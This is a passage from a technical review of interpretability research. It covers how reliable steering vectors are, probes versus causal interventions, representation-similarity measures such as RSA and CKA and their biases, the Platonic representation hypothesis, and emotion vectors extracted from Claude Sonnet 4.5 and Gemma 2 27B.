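which is always larger than b. When a = b the ratio of b to this distance is 0.71, and the ratios on Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. Using the measured shifts for a and b, the formula comes within 15% of all ten published distances. The smaller shift is therefore what geometry predicts for almost any pair of vectors.

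Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space has a similar problem. From the hidden states on 200 prompts, they found that only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions are active. But 200 states can vary in at most 199 directions, so most dimensions would look inactive in any network of this size. The covariance also measures how hidden states vary, not which directions affect the output. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the two.

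A small measured difference doesn't prove equivalence. With 100 texts in each condition, the standard error of d is about √(2/100), or 0.14, if the scores are independent. Two identical vectors would then give an average |d| of about 0.11, close to the reported value. But a single comparison could also easily miss a true difference of 0.2. Showing equivalence requires a confidence interval that lies entirely within the negligible range.

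Some of their other results fall outside that range. With 50 random vectors per trait, the mean |d| was 0.24 for politeness on Llama and 0.27 to 0.29 for sentiment on both models. It reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts similar to those used to extract the vectors. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise in the scores increases the standard deviation, which tends to make d smaller.

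The algebra still shows that outputs alone may not identify v. The experiment does not settle how far a vector can be from v and still steer the same way. A better test would start with a vector that has a large effect compared with no steering, match the lengths, and choose the additions using J itself.

### Steering that works on average

Two vectors with the same average effect can act differently on individual prompts. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors worked well for some behaviours and poorly for others, and that they had the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, testing Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Each question has one answer that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and they measured how far steering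 raised the score of the first answer relative to the second. Steering lowered this relative score on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3 to 50% across datasets.

They also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether the prompt included the answer, an instruction or worked examples. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format clearly steered better than the others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of the same experiments, shows that for many pairs of formats, how easy each dataset was to steer with one format correlated above 0.8 with how easy it was with the other. Across individual questions the correlations were much weaker, and some were negative. The vectors therefore had similar average effects but were not interchangeable in the sense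 of the null-space argument.

Agreement among the training examples best distinguished the easy datasets. Each training pair i gives an activation difference Δᵢ, and v is the average of these differences. Braun and colleagues measured this agreement as the mean cosine between the Δᵢ and v. On datasets with a higher mean cosine, steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way.

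If all N differences have the same length L, this mean cosine is

c = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ·v / (L‖v‖) = ‖v‖² / (L‖v‖) = ‖v‖/L

because the average of the Δᵢ is v. On the most steerable datasets the individual differences were about twice as long as v, which corresponds to an agreement of about 0.5. On the least steerable they were more than four times as long, so the agreement was below 0.25.

A dataset can yield a highly reproducible vector that points in a poor direction for most of its own examples, because split-half agreement can be high even when agreement among examples is low. In the simple sampling model, two samples need k = 1/c² − 1 pairs each for their vectors to have a cosine of 0.5. With two separate sets of 250 pairs, the vectors would have a cosine of 0.99 if c = 0.5 (k = 3) and 0.94 if c = 0.25 (k = 15).

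Part of the link between agreement and effect size is automatic, because Braun and colleagues added the steering vector v without rescaling it, and low agreement makes v shorter, which weakens its effect. The link between agreement and the share of questions that moved the wrong way is better evidence, since to first order the length of v doesn't affect the sign of a change.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They measured steerability as the slope of the answer score against steering strength. Besides agreement, they tested a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two classes.

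| | Correlation with steerability, six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement among differences | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

To find out why, they generated artificial hidden states with a known concept direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the recovered and true directions. This suggests that steering fails when the examples don't recover the right direction, although the true direction is unknown in the real models. The slope has the same problem with length as before, unless all vectors are first scaled to a common length.

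Separation between the classes can also guide the choice of layer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied five behaviours in three models. They ranked 22 layers by how many standard deviations separate the two classes along v, then tried steering only at the top three. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from searching all 22 layers. For free text, the median was 90 to 100%, depending on which tokens were used to compute the vector. Predicting whether steering would succeed on a single example was harder. The position of the example's hidden state along v was a good predictor on well-separated multiple-choice datasets but an inconsistent one in free text.

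Not every measure of separation predicts how well steering works. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between the size of the activation difference and how strongly the steered texts expressed the trait. This is consistent with the signal-to-noise result, because a large raw difference can have an even larger spread around it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) suggests that separation along an axis can also fail as a predictor because it ignores the component of each example's difference perpendicular to that axis, and that component can help or hinder steering.

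A vector that works on one task may also fail on another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors extracted from prompts that ask for a particular style. Their effects dropped significantly when the model was summarising text or writing emails.

### Decoding, affecting and using

A direction can carry information about a concept, affect the output when someone shifts the activations along it, or be what the model uses on ordinary text. It can have some of these properties without the others. For example, suppose a network has three hidden entries, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and its output is h₁ + h₂. On real texts, h₁ is 1 for polite requests and 0 for others, h₂ is always 0, and h₃ is a copy of h₁.

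A probe on h₃ detects politeness perfectly, but changing h₃ does not affect the output. Adding 1 to h₂ changes the output as much as adding 1 to h₁, even though h₂ does not contribute to the output on real texts. h₁ is the only one of the three that is decodable, changes the output when altered, and contributes to the output on real texts.

Joshi and colleagues organise such claims with Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its three rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (would changing A have changed B in this particular case?). Evidence for one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal:

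| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Refusal can be decoded from this layer" | A probe predicts refusal on new prompts | Whether later layers use the information |
| "This direction affects refusal" | Changing the hidden state along it changes the refusal rate | Whether other directions do the same, and whether it works on other prompts |
| "This is the direction the model uses" | Removing it from unsteered runs changes refusal, and tests rule out the alternatives | Whether the same holds outside the tested prompts |

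The third claim in the table refers to "the direction", which implies that there is only one, so the evidence must also rule out other directions. This claim is different from the ladder's third rung, which concerns single cases, such as what change would have made the model refuse a prompt it complied with. Joshi and colleagues call the hypotheses that the evidence cannot separate an equivalence class, and v plus the null space of J is an example. The class depends on the available tests. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two vectors can give equal politeness scores but quite different next-token scores.

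A probe can decode a concept accurately at a layer where steering does not change the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes that exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Logit lens accuracy was a better predictor of steering effects. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer and checks whether the correct next word ranks first. Across 24 concepts in five models, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

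Some of that correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are near zero. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the larger ones. The tasks also favour the logit lens, because Billa measured steering by the probability of a single next word. Billa's result is compatible with Hundia and colleagues' success in using class separation to choose layers. They measured separation along the vector they added, whereas a probe can use any direction, and they left out the first ten layers.

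Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined the gap inside a single truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and used a direction that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder split the hidden states into 16,384 features, each with a direction dᵢ and an activity zᵢ. The probe's score is then approximately

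w·h ≈ Σ zᵢ (w·dᵢ)

so a feature contributes to the score only if it is both aligned with the probe and active.

They ranked the features by alignment, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each one, using gradients. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features, though chance would give about 2. Then they removed sets of 16 features from the hidden states and recorded how many answers changed and how far the probe's score shifted.

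| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted its score three times as far as the features high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. Alignment with a probe's weights therefore poorly predicts how much a feature affects the output. The contrast was weaker on statements not used for the ranking, where removing features high on both lists changed 12.2% of answers and removing features high only on the probe's list changed 8.5%.

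The study's title claims more than this table supports. The features that contribute most to the probe's score, when measured by both activity and alignment, also changed the most answers. The mistake is judging a feature's importance from the weights alone, as it would be with the classifier that gave a large weight to a sensor recording only the heartbeat. Tiwari and colleagues avoided logistic regression for a related reason. Changing its penalty left training accuracy at 0.98 or higher, but only about 4 of the top 30 features under the heaviest penalty were also in the top 30 with no penalty.

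Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects the output on unsteered text. Whether the model uses it to represent truth is less clear. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that ranked high on both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Part of the imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. But the same pattern could also occur if these features make the model more likely to answer "True" whatever the statement.

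## How similarity measures compare two representations

Similarity measures compare how two networks arrange the same inputs, because directions in one network usually cannot be compared directly with directions in the other. Researchers run the same n inputs through both networks and store the hidden states as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. Matching rows of X and Y come from the same input, but columns in the same position have no particular relation.

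### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists faced this problem first, because nobody knows which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008 to compare brains without matching their neurons. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the method as recording a pattern of activity for each item in each system, computing the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns within each system, and correlating the two resulting tables. The items can be images, sentences or, in work on emotion vectors, directions.

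Take three items, with two-entry hidden states in network A and three-entry hidden states in network B:

| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (3, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Car | (0, 4) | (3, 6, 6) |

The Euclidean distances within each network, and their deviations from the network's average, are:

| Pair | Distance in A | Deviation | Distance in B | Deviation |
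|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The correlation is the sum of the products of the deviations, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

[(−1)(−3) + 0·3 + 1·0] / √(2 · 18) = 3/6 = 0.5

Cat and dog are the closest pair in both networks, but the farthest pair differs. Researchers often correlate the ranks of the distances instead, which compares only their order. Here the ranks are 1, 2, 3 in one network and 1, 3, 2 in the other, and their correlation is also 0.5.

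Three distances have only six possible orders, and half of them give a rank correlation of at least 0.5, so this result provides almost no evidence. Fifty items would give 1,225 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each item appears in 49 of them. Researchers therefore usually judge an RSA correlation by shuffling the item labels and recomputing the correlation many times.

### Four other measures on the same items

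Linear CKA starts by subtracting the average hidden state from every row. It then builds a table of dot products between inputs for each network, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and takes the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that this equals

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

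where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

The Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation. Researchers centre both matrices, scale each so that its squared entries sum to 1, and pad the narrower one with columns of zeros. Then

d² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2s

where the minimum is over all rotations Q, and s is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. Expanding the square gives 1 + 1 minus twice a cross term, and s is the largest value that the cross term can take. The fitted rotation can also serve to carry directions from one network to the other.

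Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then repeats this with sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common summary is the mean of the squared correlations.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the identity of each input's closest companions. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first network, and N_Y(i) is the same for the second, then

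overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

In the example with k = 1, cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours in both networks. Car is closest to cat in A and to dog in B, so the overlap is 2/3.

The table gives all five scores for the example. The last column gives each measure's average score over all six ways of matching A's items with B's, which is the score to expect when the matching is arbitrary.

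| Measure | Correct matching | Average over six matchings |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | 0.50 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Procrustes distance, squared (0 is identical) | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A CKA of 0.72 is only 0.10 above its own average, so it does not necessarily show stronger agreement than an RSA correlation of 0.50. CCA gives a perfect score for every matching. After centring, three items vary in at most two dimensions, and A's states fill both, so some weighted sum of A's two entries can reproduce any scores that B assigns to the items.

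### Which differences each measure ignores

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Same vector added to all states | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| RSA, cosine distance | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| RSA, correlation distance | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
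| Procrustes distance | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Neighbour overlap, Euclidean distance | Same | Same | Same | Can change |

RSA has three rows because its invariances depend on the distance. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), which corrects RSA and CKA for similarity already present in the inputs, guarantees invariance under rotation only if the measure that compares two inputs is also invariant under rotation. The correlation distance, which is popular in neuroscience, is not. It is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across their entries, so it subtracts each pattern's mean from its entries. This subtraction singles out the direction of the all-ones vector, as LayerNorm does.

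Each "Same" in the table marks a difference between networks that the measure can't detect. If a network's states are linearly independent and have at least as many entries as there are inputs, some invertible map turns them into the states of any other such network of the same width. Any measure that ignores invertible maps, such as CCA, must therefore give both networks the same score. Kornblith and colleagues prove this as their first theorem. With 4,096 entries, CCA needs well over 4,096 inputs to give an informative score.

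Kornblith et al. also argue that a similarity measure should register a difference when some axes are stretched more than others, because gradient descent learns faster along directions with high variance, and because networks trained from different seeds share their largest directions of variation. To test this, they trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, then checked how often each measure matched a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the mean squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). In transformers this gap disappeared, and CCA did slightly better than most of the alternatives.

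This test favours CKA for matching layers, but it doesn't show which differences matter for other questions. A measure should ignore invertible linear maps, as CCA does, when the question is whether two models offer the same information to a linear probe, but not when the question is which inputs a network places close together. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks, applies an invertible linear map that changes what the network does, so it is unclear whether a measure should ignore that map.

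### High scores for unrelated networks

The CKA baseline of 0.62 in the example is a general problem with small samples. Suppose X and Y are n × p matrices of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of a column of X and a column of Y has an expected square of n. There are p² such pairs, so ‖YᵀX‖² is about p²n. In XᵀX, each of the p diagonal entries is about n, and each of the roughly p² other entries has an expected square of n. This gives

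‖XᵀX‖² ≈ pn² + p²n = pn(n + p)

and the same for Y. The score for two unrelated representations is therefore

CKA ≈ p²n / [pn(n + p)] = p / (p + n)

With 100 inputs and 4,096 entries, that is 0.98.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, came across the bias while studying model fingerprinting, which tries to determine whether someone has copied and modified another company's model. They generated pairs of unrelated random matrices with 200 rows and 8,192 columns and measured a CKA of 0.976, as the formula predicts. They trace the bias to the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so each table has large self-similarities on the diagonal and small values elsewhere. Any two such tables therefore look alike.

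The correction removes the diagonals. If K and L are the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, the corrected similarity is

H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + S(K)S(L) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(KL) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and S is the sum of all entries. The last two terms replace the usual centring. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)), and for the same random matrices it was 0.001.

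In real networks the bias is usually smaller, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, the same derivation gives D/(D + n), where

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

is an effective number of dimensions. D equals p only if all the variances are equal. This fits what Tang and colleagues found when they repeated an existing fingerprinting method on 14 language models with 200 prompts. Debiasing lowered the average CKA of unrelated models only from 0.718 to 0.646.

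High CKA is poor evidence that one model was copied from another, which limits its use for fingerprinting. In a comparison of seven unrelated pretrained models, every pair had a debiased CKA between 0.61 and 0.80. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training accounts for part of the similarity, and architecture or the prompts account for much of the rest. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b was more similar to the separately trained Qwen2.5-7b (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

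### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

Cosine tables have a different problem. In many language models all hidden states share a large common component, and this anisotropy pushes every cosine towards 1. Suppose each state is c + xᵢ, where c is the shared part, and every xᵢ is perpendicular to c and has length r. Then

cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) = (‖c‖² + xᵢ·xⱼ) / (‖c‖² + r²)

If c, the component shared by all inputs, is ten times as long as the individual parts, cosines of −1, 0 and 1 between those parts become cosines of 0.980, 0.990 and 1 between the full representations. Two inputs with a cosine of 0.99 would then have nothing in common beyond c.

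An RSA correlation computed from such a table does not change, because every cosine s has become a·s + b, with the same positive a and the same b for all pairs. The correlation subtracts the mean, which removes b, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes a. Linear rescaling, such as stretching cosines between 0.98 and 1 to fill the range from 0 to 1, can therefore make a table easier to read, but it cannot create agreement between two tables or correct a distorted one.

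Real tables are distorted because the individual parts differ in length. For example, with ‖c‖ still 10, one pair of inputs might have perpendicular individual parts of length 1, while another has individual parts of length 3 that are 60° apart. Without c, the cosines are 0 and 0.5, so the second pair is more similar. With c, they are 100/101 = 0.990 and 104.5/109 = 0.959, so the first pair is more similar. Rescaling the table can't restore the original order, but subtracting the average hidden state before computing the cosines can, if that average is close to c.

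Centring does not help when one dimension varies far more than the others, as an outlier coordinate of the residual stream does. Suppose one of 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates has a standard deviation of 20 and the rest have 1. The large coordinate accounts for about a third of the average squared distance between two inputs, but over 99% of the variation in that distance from pair to pair, so an RSA correlation of squared distances depends almost entirely on that coordinate.

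CKA has the same weakness, as an equivalent formula of Kornblith and colleagues shows:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²)

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are unit vectors that describe how the inputs are spread along each principal component of the two networks, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the corresponding variances. CKA weights each match between components by the product of their variances. If two networks share the large coordinate and nothing else, their CKA is 400²/(400² + 767), or 0.995, given enough inputs. Debiasing would not lower this score, because the networks do match on the coordinate that dominates it. Whitening would give all directions equal weight, but it would also amplify noise and, like CCA, require very large samples.

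### What stable scores leave open

The pattern of CKA between a model's layers can be very reproducible across training seeds. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained language models with 254 million parameters, some of them first on symbolic data such as logical derivations. They computed the CKA between every pair of layers in each model and compared the resulting tables across three seeds. After 10 billion tokens of text, the tables correlated at 0.993 to 0.996, and corresponding entries differed by 0.014 to 0.020 on average.

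The fairest test is the model without symbolic training, where the correlation was 0.996. The other models started from a network already trained on symbols, and the seeds presumably changed only the parts added afterwards. Some of the agreement also comes from the architecture, because each layer adds to the residual stream, which makes neighbouring layers similar in any transformer. The tables compare layers only within one model, so although they show that different seeds produce the same stages of processing, the fifth layers of two models could still arrange the inputs differently.

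Two models can also have similar hidden states and reach different answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models, and later to two larger ones. CKA between models averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Usama and Chang had expected hidden states to be most similar on the problems that models solve. This was true in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

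These scores are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang used uncorrected CKA with about 200 problems in each group. Unrelated networks would score about 0.91 if their states had 2,048 entries and varied equally in all directions. The true baseline must be lower, but it depends on D, which could easily differ between hard and easy problems. Usama and Chang report that networks with random weights score higher than trained ones, 0.864 against 0.612, and conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. Tang and colleagues used debiased CKA and found that trained networks score higher. The prompts and models differed between the two studies, so bias may not fully explain the disagreement.

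CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe can first predict whether the model will answer correctly, and 0.274, the lowest score, in the layers after that point. Bias is less of a concern for the lowest score because it raises CKA, so the real agreement in those later layers is probably even lower. A probe trained on one model to predict its correct answers reached 66% accuracy on other models, slightly above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carry this information changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers. The models seem to encode problems in similar ways but process them differently afterward.

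Raising a similarity score on purpose need not make representations more similar. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, studied brain recordings of people imagining movements of their hands, feet or tongue. Engineers routinely recentre each person's data on a common reference so that one decoder works for everyone. In recordings of 19 people, recentring cut a classifier's accuracy at identifying the person from 96% to the chance level of 5%. But each person's dissimilarity table stayed the same to 13 decimal places, because recentring does not change the distance they used. An unchanged RSA score is therefore no evidence that recentring failed to align the data, since RSA with this distance cannot detect recentring.

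They then trained a network with an extra reward for high CKA between people. CKA rose within the training batches, but as they increased the reward's weight from 0 to 30, the RSA correlation between people on new data fell slightly, from 0.153 to 0.135. The gap between agreement and its noise ceiling shrank only because the ceiling fell by 0.074. With five imagined movements, each table has only ten distances, so the fall in the RSA correlation is probably noise. The study still gives a good reason to report the agreement and the ceiling separately, not just the gap between them.

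### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used these measures to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. Their main new evidence compared language models with vision models. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then measured how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with those of its caption. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.

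Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models would score higher on some measures even without any real similarity. They tend to be wider, which raises the chance level of CKA and Procrustes similarity. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 in this test.

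Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing of images and captions, find the best pair of layers again, and repeat this many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. In the three-item example, one of the wrong matchings has a CKA of 0.96, so the correct matching's 0.72 becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues correlated each similarity measure with the language models' ability across 204 pairs of language and vision models. Calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but left it near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

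*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up locality with sensitivity to exact distances, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. This overlap also grew with model ability after calibration, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

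The minimum spanning tree is less global than its name suggests, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. A high correlation with neighbour overlap is therefore partly due to how the tree is constructed.

Their test of distances is more convincing. They multiplied each shared link by

exp(−|log(d_X / d_Y)| / t)

where d_X and d_Y are the link's rescaled lengths in the two networks and a small t punishes mismatches harder. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at t = 1 and 39% at t = 0.1. Scores had to fall as t shrank, but the growth with model ability flattened as well, for the trees and for neighbours. The networks increasingly agree on which images belong together without increasingly agreeing on how far apart they are.

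Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbour result shows convergence. In a collection of only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and two models can pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large collection, a vision model might match a photo of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in large collections, so the drop is specific to comparisons between vision and language.

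An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the two kinds of model clearly share some structure. Koepke and colleagues accept this but say that the structure is coarse, and they interpret the "local" similarity that survived calibration as coarse too. If k grows with the collection so that it always covers the closest 1%, the overlap stays stable, and so does its tendency to increase with language ability.

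The choice of measure also affects the result in Koepke and colleagues' own data. On a standard set of labelled photos with long captions, similarity between language and vision models was 83 to 92% of the similarity between two vision models under CKA, but only 51 to 58% under RSA. Three principal components carried 80% of the weight in CKA. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three, the RSA correlation was 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. The remaining components were similar across models of the same kind, so they were not just noise.

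They also found that newer language models aligned with vision models less well than the trend up to 2024 predicted from their scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this shortfall to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between overlap with a vision model and scores on a knowledge test was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.26 with another set of short captions. With careful human descriptions of photos, it was 0.66 both before and after calibration, and it was still 0.59 when the descriptions were shortened to a tenth of their length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability.

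Noisy captions would hide similarity between representations, just as noisy directions lower a cosine. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) corrects for this by using several captions for each item. With one caption per item, a 22-million-parameter sentence encoder aligned better with vision than every 7-billion-parameter language model in the study. After the correction, it fell behind one family of language models on one of the two datasets. Rankings of models by alignment can therefore change when caption noise is corrected, even if the similarity measure stays the same.

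Herbst and colleagues answer the objection about newer models, but the one about coarseness still applies because they also used ten neighbours out of 1,024. With good captions, the overlap between language and vision models rose above 0.3. That is higher than for CLIP and SigLIP 2, two systems trained to match images with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 between models of the same kind.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) supports a stronger form of convergence by comparing how hidden states affect the output. For each word, it finds the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word or recognise that class of object. The sets of vectors from language and vision models mostly match after a single rotation, so they have similar angles between vectors as well as similar neighbours. Adding a rotated vector from a text-only model to part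 of an image's representation changed which object a vision–language model reported there. This last result is weaker evidence about networks trained only on images, because a vision–language model has also learned from text.

These findings are compatible if "converge" can mean more than one thing. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by all the criteria they pass, ordered by which criteria imply which others. For example, matching all distances implies matching all neighbours, but not the reverse. On the Wikipedia images, language and vision models agree far more than chance on the closest 1% of neighbours, but much less on exact distances.

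## Emotion vectors across models and extraction settings

Researchers have extracted emotion vectors from about two dozen models, often with nearly the same procedure. They have used these vectors to make claims about single numbers, principal axes, clusters, nearest neighbours and whole similarity tables, which are most of the kinds of claim discussed so far. Some of these claims held when the model changed but not when the list of emotions or the texts changed.

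### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at a layer about two-thirds of the way up.

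Let μₑ be the average hidden state over the stories about emotion e, counting only tokens from the 50th onward, and let μ̄ be the average of μₑ over all 171 emotions. The emotion vector is

vₑ = (I − UUᵀ)(μₑ − μ̄)

The columns of U are the top principal components of the hidden states on neutral dialogues, enough to explain half the variance. Multiplying by I − UUᵀ removes these directions, along which the hidden states vary even in text without emotional content.

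The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for about 27% of their variance and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is). The second accounted for about 14% and had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how agitated or calm it is). The ratings, from a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian, cover 45 of the emotions. K-means clustering grouped the vectors into ten families, such as "Exuberant Joy" and "Hostile Anger". Sofroniew and colleagues also reported that steering with the vectors can make the model misbehave, but the replications concern how the vectors are arranged.

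The procedure subtracts μ̄, so every vector depends on the whole list of emotions. Suppose the average states for joy, pride and sadness are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), so the joy and pride vectors have a cosine of 0. Adding despair at (−1, −1) moves the mean to (−0.25, −0.25) and raises that cosine to 0.38, even though the average states for joy and pride are unchanged. Cosines from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same list.

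### The replication on Gemma 2 27B

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as a chat assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set to the same design. Hollowell kept every setting the original study disclosed and read layer 31 of 46.

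| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| First component and valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Second component and arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 45 rated emotions. The 95% intervals for Gemma run from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Claude's values fall inside these intervals, but the intervals are wide enough to include quite different values too.

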